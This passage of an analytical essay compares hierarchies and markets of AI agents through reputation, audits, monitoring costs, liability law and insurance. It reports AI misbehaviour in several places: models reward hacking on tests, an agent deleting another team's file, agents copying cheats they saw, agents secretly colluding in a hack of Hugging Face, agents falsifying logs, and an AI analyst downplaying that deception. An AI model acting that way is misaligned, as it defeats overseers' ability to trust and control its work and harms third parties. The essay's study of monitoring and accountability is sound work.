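The scheme also adjusts success rates for short records. A simple version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. A new name with two successes out of two is then rated at 75%, while a supplier with 95 out of 100 is rated at 94%. This makes abandoning a good name less attractive.

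In simulations, the combined ranking did better than rankings based on usage or competence alone. But Krishanamachari and Rajesh recommend halving the weight of old results every one to seven days. Even at seven days, a bad week has only a sixteenth of its weight four weeks later, so a supplier caught skimping might just wait instead of changing its name. A longer memory would deter skimping better, though the ranking would then respond more slowly when a supplier changes its model.

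The audits have to satisfy the deterrence condition too. If the platform audits 5% of relationships, the penalty for a false report must be at least 20 times what the buyer gains from it, and if it audits 1%, at least 100 times. The audits also can't correct a buyer's honest errors, such as reporting a success because it didn't notice a missing lawsuit.

### How often different models cheat

Some of the skimping comes from the model rather than its owner. In reward hacking, an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that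 another team was still using.

The table gives the share of runs with cheating for six of the models. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The last column shows the fees an outside agent's owner would lose if the same cheating rates applied to the agent's searches and the buyer checked a fifth of them.

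| Model | Runs with cheating | Owner's expected loss per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $1.64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $3.20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $7.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $20.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $25.12 |

An owner in this position should be willing to pay about 25 cents more per job to run Astra instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The penalty works even if it doesn't change how the model behaves, because the owner chooses the model. If the buyer never checked, the owner would have no reason to pay more and would choose the cheaper model.

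The rates probably won't carry over exactly to other work. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), says that in July 2026 AISI found cheating attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when it gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity tasks. Neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning reliably revealed the cheating. Gray Swan's results are most useful for deciding which models to test first on one's own tasks.

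### Correcting and replacing agents

It is much less clear that penalties deter the agents themselves. An agent has no money to lose, and whether the prospect of rejection changes its behaviour depends on its training and instructions.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. These agents only saw a teammate's work rejected and faced no fine themselves, so the experiments mainly show that making an example of one agent is a weak deterrent.

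Exposure also had lasting effects. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. An operator should therefore remove cheats from its agents' shared files as well as reject them. Competing suppliers, who rarely see one another's work, have less of this problem.

A hierarchy has to rely on correction and replacement instead. The operator can rewrite an agent's instructions, take away a tool, or switch to another model, and can apply each change to every copy at once. The operator also keeps the old agent's notes, which a buyer usually loses when it drops a supplier. *Just for fun theory of firm 9* makes the same comparison, noting that an employer who fires a secretary keeps the office equipment, while a fired grocer keeps the shop.

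The operator first has to discover that a model is cheating. If the model cheats on a share *r* of its jobs, *n* random checks find at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding one, the operator needs 4 checks at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, 72 at Claude Fable 5.2's and 373 at Astra's. At $0.50 per check, these cost $2, $36 and $186.50.

The operator pays this cost once for each model, and again when the model or the work changes substantially, whereas the buyer in the earlier example pays $0.10 on every job, or $100 over 1,000 jobs. By this measure, a hierarchy costs less to monitor than a market only when cheating is common, though rare cheating may not be worth finding unless a single case could do serious damage.

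### What one operator failed to see

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In 25 cases agents did both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the operators had applied it. This supports the view that hierarchies are easy to monitor.

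An incident in July 2026 is the hardest test of that view so far. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

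Although none of the agents officially worked for another, they had formed a hierarchy of their own. One of them gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The incident shows that an operator can own every agent and still not know what they are doing. It doesn't show that an orchestrator would have missed the problem, because these agents were not subagents under one.

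To investigate afterwards, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, mainly to analyse the messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts. That is roughly $300 per transcript, compared with 5 cents for the quick reading described earlier. They had to leave much of the work to AI agents that, in their view, were often unreliable.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the findings on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example in which an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and a second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analyst did this on purpose. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the activity according to Greenblatt (2026). A monitor built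 on another company's model might have judged the agents differently.

The logs were not entirely reliable either, since about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The investigators noticed only small, obvious test falsifications, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. An operator that depends on logs should therefore also keep a separate record that its agents can't alter.

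Random sampling could have revealed the problem, but perhaps not early. Suppose OpenAI was running 30,000 agents. Once 1,200 had taken part, carefully reading 74 random transcripts would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one from a participating agent, at a cost of about $22,000 at the investigators' rate. In the first few hours, when only about 50 had joined, the same chance would have required about 1,800 transcripts and more than $500,000. Automated alerts for any contact between supposedly isolated agents would probably be cheaper, and more useful than having people approve individual steps.

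The agents' behaviour also shows the limits of deterrence. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. This kept many from submitting such answers, but it also led them to look for ways to fool the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many of those thought they were already disqualified, so the threat of failure did little to deter them. An owner with a deposit at risk would have had more to lose.

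The test was unusual in ways that encouraged cheating. Agents had to break into software, and many of those that joined in had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The investigation covered only part of July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't tell from it how well ordinary monitoring would have worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings.

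Afterwards, OpenAI said of the main model involved, "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". As the single operator, it could do this for every copy and give investigators more than a thousand transcripts. If the agents had belonged to hundreds of owners, somebody would have had to persuade each one to do the same.

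## Who answers for the result

Even complete logs would not settle who has to answer for a mistake. "Accountability" can mean three things, and a system can have one without the others. Tracing means being able to find out what happened. Explaining means that a particular person or organization has to justify the result. Paying means that someone has to compensate for the loss.

Suppose the report on the company leaves out the patent suit and the firm buys the company. A court then halts sales of the main product, which costs the firm $20 million. The firm might be able to tell from a log which search missed the suit, even if nobody had agreed to defend that search. An insurer might pay part of the loss without knowing anything about court records.

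| | Tracing | Explaining | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchy** | Good, if the operator keeps logs that its agents can't alter | The operator answers for everything | Outsiders can claim from the operator, but the operator has nobody to claim from |
| **Market** | Good only up to the edge of each supplier's system | Each supplier answers for its part, and the buyer for the whole | Suppliers pay what their contracts require, if they have the money |
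| **Hybrid** | As good as the records that the operator demands | The operator also answers for its choice of suppliers | The operator can demand deposits or insurance before anyone bids |
| **Peer network** | Hard, because messages go in all directions | No agent is in charge, so the question goes to the owners | Depends on who owns the agents |

Whether it helps to have one operator answer for everything depends on who suffers the loss. A stranger harmed by the firm's agents would know whom to sue. In the example, though, if the firm ran its own agents, it would be both the operator and the victim, so it would probably bear the whole $20 million.

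### Why responsibility may stay behind

An orchestrator working on an acquisition can send a search to an outside supplier in seconds, but the firm's lawyer still has to tell the board whether the company is safe to buy. The theory in *Redrawing the AI Map* separates the interface boundary, where a request comes in and the system routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where somebody reviews the result, signs it and keeps the evidence to defend it. Cheaper buying easily moves the interface boundary but may not move the accountability boundary.

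The theory centers on accountability assets, which are whatever makes an AI-supported result legitimate, auditable, reviewable and assignable to a responsible party. For the lawsuits part, these might include a record of the courts searched, a review procedure and a lawyer with authority to sign. As general-purpose models make the research itself easier to copy, these assets should make up more of what a buyer pays for.

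How a firm should organize a piece of work then depends on how much it costs to verify the result and how easily responsibility for it can pass to another organization. If verification is cheap and responsibility is easy to transfer, an orchestrator can treat the work as a component and buy it anywhere. If verification is expensive or responsibility is hard to transfer, the work should stay with whoever holds the accountability assets. A job that includes both kinds of work should be split.

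This is stricter than comparing prices. For example, the search of court records fails the verification condition unless the firm uses its decoy companies, because missed cases are otherwise expensive to find.

The argument is entirely theoretical, with seven propositions and illustrations from fields such as auditing and procurement, but no measurements. It also risks being circular, as critics once said of Coase's theory, because anyone could claim that work stayed in-house because responsibility for it was hard to transfer. The argument doesn't clearly favour hierarchy either, because the organization that holds the accountability assets can be the supplier. An audit firm, for example, sells its signature together with its work. Similarly, a firm that can't defend a search of court records itself could buy the search from a law firm that will defend it.

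*Redrawing the AI Map* also describes a problem it calls rule debt. Suppose someone writes "ignore lawsuits under $50,000" into the orchestrator's instructions. The instruction is now company policy, but it has no owner, version history or tests. After a few hundred such instructions, the firm will have to find them all and compare them with its official rules. Until it does, nobody may be able to say who chose $50,000, even if the log records exactly how the agent applied it.

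### Approvals that nobody has time to understand

Naming a person to approve the work doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider companies where agents write software, automated tests check it and a person approves each change. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, this can happen even when everyone knows who is responsible for approval.

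Orchestrators often don't supply the missing understanding, because they check whether steps are complete rather than whether results are right. In one of the paper's examples, a job counts as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the system has at least two confirmations, none of which requires running the program. Another piece of code looks for the words "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. These examples are schematic, and an orchestrator can also check content, as those in the scaling study did.

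A human reviewer can understand only a limited number of changes a day. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 15 minutes to understand each change, so the limit is 24. If agents produce 20 changes a day, an approval can mean that the reviewer understood the change. If they produce 240, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each and will mostly look at whether the tests passed, but the approval will look the same in the records.

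Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because each extra test result gives a busy reviewer another reason not to read the code. The argument is plausible if the concern is whether reviewers can explain what they approved, but it is much weaker if the concern is safety, since better tests can also stop faulty changes that a hurried reviewer would have approved. A company's software might become safer while its reviewers understand less of what they sign off on.

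They derive the vacuum from assumptions and say it needs no empirical validation. The assumptions include that every change needs its own approval, that the company favours speed, and that nobody owns a batch of changes as a whole. A possible remedy is to drop the last assumption and make one reviewer responsible for the whole day's output. The reviewer could read 24 of the 240 changes at random and hold back the batch if any were bad. If 5% of the changes were faulty, the reviewer would have a better than 70% chance of seeing at least one of them.

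Whoever owns the batch also needs time and information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses a similar pairing of responsibility and resources for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the code, a provider has to divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people in those roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

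A market has the same weakness when one evaluator judges thousands of jobs. It can do better when buyers check their own purchases, because more buyers can check more work. If 60 firms bought those 240 pieces of work, each would have four to read.

### Employees, contractors and machines

English and American law has two models for who pays for a mistake. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A client generally doesn't have to pay for harm caused by an independent contractor, unless, for example, the client chose the contractor carelessly or had a duty that the law doesn't let anyone delegate. Courts distinguish employees from contractors partly by how much control the hirer has over how the worker does the job.

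A subagent under an orchestrator looks like an employee by that test, and an outside agent working for a fixed price looks like a contractor. Employers answer for wrongs their employees commit, and the victim can usually sue the employee as well. But an agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money or appear in court, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be negligent.

The contractor model fits the agent's owner better than it fits the agent, because a supplier that runs an agent is a contractor using a machine. It can still be hard to tell who controls the agent, since one company may have trained the model, another may have written the agent's instructions, and the buyer may direct it every day. Courts will probably ask whether each company was careful in its own role and whether the software was defective.

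### What European law covers

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), count software as a product and make manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they took care. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

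Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October. Austria's had not received a government bill by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies a claim.

When people suffer physical harm, the directive makes it harder for all the suppliers to escape responsibility. Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a program for treating sepsis, built from eight purchased modules, and a defect in one module injures a patient.

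- **Whom to sue.** The patient can claim the full loss from the vendor or from the module's maker. No contract between the two can take that right away.
- **Who pays in the end.** A vendor that has paid can try to recover the money from the module's maker. If the maker is a small business, the vendor can agree in advance not to, which may make it easier for newcomers to sell.
- **Bad instructions.** The module's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, the legal equivalent of an orchestrator's bad brief.
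- **Missing records.** Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this.

The rule on evidence gives companies a reason to keep good logs, because poor tracing can make them pay.

None of this would help the firm that bought the wrong company. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover bad investments, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that lose their users' money. It also reports that JPMorgan's clients bear any losses caused by the bank's own agent.

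An operator doesn't necessarily avoid the directive by running agents in-house. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use. An operator that builds its own agent system could therefore be liable as a manufacturer if the system injures someone, even if it never sells the system. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, which seems right, because the adviser only uses a product that someone else made.

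The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, and divides them between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on another company's system, substantially modifies the system, or turns it to a high-risk use. A firm that switched its company-research agent to ranking job applicants would probably take on those duties. Most of the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, after lawmakers postponed them this year. In *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliamentary Research Service expects the act to take full effect in 2028.

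The Commission withdrew a separate EU proposal on AI liability that would have filled some of the gaps. Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* how hard it has become to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided by October over reviving liability rules. In the United States, senators from both parties want companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

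### One operator in court

It is easier to decide whom to hold responsible when agents have a single operator. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack its agents made on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and set up the test, so the state did not have to work out which of hundreds of owners to sue.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. Because these claims concern OpenAI's own decisions, the state doesn't need to decide whether an agent resembles an employee. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,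 OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

It is clear who must explain the result, but tracing it went less well. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks, and that the company has answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public documents and redacted messages. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint.

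It is also unclear who will pay and how much. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, return improperly obtained money, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead. The complaint's title doesn't include damages, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover what the attack cost it.

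### When the supplier used another supplier

It is harder to decide who answers for the company report if the firm bought the search. Suppose it paid a supplier $50. The supplier searched most courts itself and paid a subcontractor $10 to search the rest, including the court where the competitor had filed the patent suit. The subcontractor's agent missed the suit.

The firm can trace the mistake to its supplier, but may not learn that a subcontractor was involved. Under a standard such as A2A, the firm also has no right to see how either agent worked. In principle, it is easier to decide who must explain the mistake, because a supplier that promises a result normally remains answerable for it even if it subcontracts the work. In practice, the supplier can say it chose a subcontractor with a good record, and the subcontractor can say it followed its instructions.

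If both contracts limit liability to the fee, the firm recovers $50 of its $20 million loss, and the supplier recovers $10 from the subcontractor. The firm could have recovered nothing from its own subagent. But the market weakens the incentive to be careful, because the two companies that control the search bear almost none of the loss from a failed search, whereas in a hierarchy the company that controls the search bears all of it.

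### What contracts, warranties and insurance can do

Defenders of markets can reply that the parties chose a bad contract. A supplier could sell a warranty with each search, promising a fixed payment if it misses a case that matters. If a careful supplier misses one in 10,000 searches and a careless one misses one in 1,000, the warranty has to add these amounts to their prices:

| Payment if the supplier misses a case that matters | Careful supplier adds | Careless supplier adds |
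|---|---|---|
| $50 (the fee) | $0.005 | $0.05 |
| $100,000 | $10 | $100 |
| $20 million | $2,000 | $20,000 |

With a $100,000 warranty, the careful supplier can charge $60 and the careless one has to charge $150. The buyer can now infer something about quality from the price, and the suppliers only need to know their average error rates. Full cover costs far more than the search, so few buyers would want it for routine work. The firm also knows much better than the supplier how much money depends on the search, so it makes sense for the firm to choose the amount of cover.

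A careless supplier could undercut everyone by promising $100,000 that it doesn't have. Buyers can guard against this by requiring a deposit or insurance. An insurer that covers many suppliers would have its own reason to inspect them, and would see claims from far more buyers than any single firm would. The insurer should leave part of each loss with the supplier, since a fully insured supplier has less reason to be careful.

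Shared models make such insurance riskier. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 suppliers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 10 claims a year, and if the suppliers' mistakes are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 1 in 500. If all the suppliers run the same model and fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Past claims may also be less useful for predicting future ones once suppliers switch to a new model.

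Insurance alone is no reason to prefer markets, because an operator can insure its own agents too. Contracts bind only the parties who sign them. They could have divided the loss precisely among the firm, the supplier and the subcontractor, but they could not have settled in advance what OpenAI owed Hugging Face. Precise terms can also put the loss on whoever has the least bargaining power, and JPMorgan's clients may feel that this happened to them.

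Markets therefore dilute responsibility most when purchases are cheap and made on standard terms, and least when losses are common enough for insurers to price and the buyer insists on insurance. For the searches in the company report, the firm could require its approved suppliers to name their subcontractors, hold those subcontractors to the same terms, and carry insurance. It could also have each supplier leave a sealed log with a third party, who would open it only in a dispute. This would protect the supplier's methods, much as European courts can protect trade secrets when they order a company to disclose evidence.

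Under those terms, the firm would receive $100,000 and find out which agent missed the case. But its board would still ask the lawyer why the firm had relied on a $60 search when $20 million was at stake.
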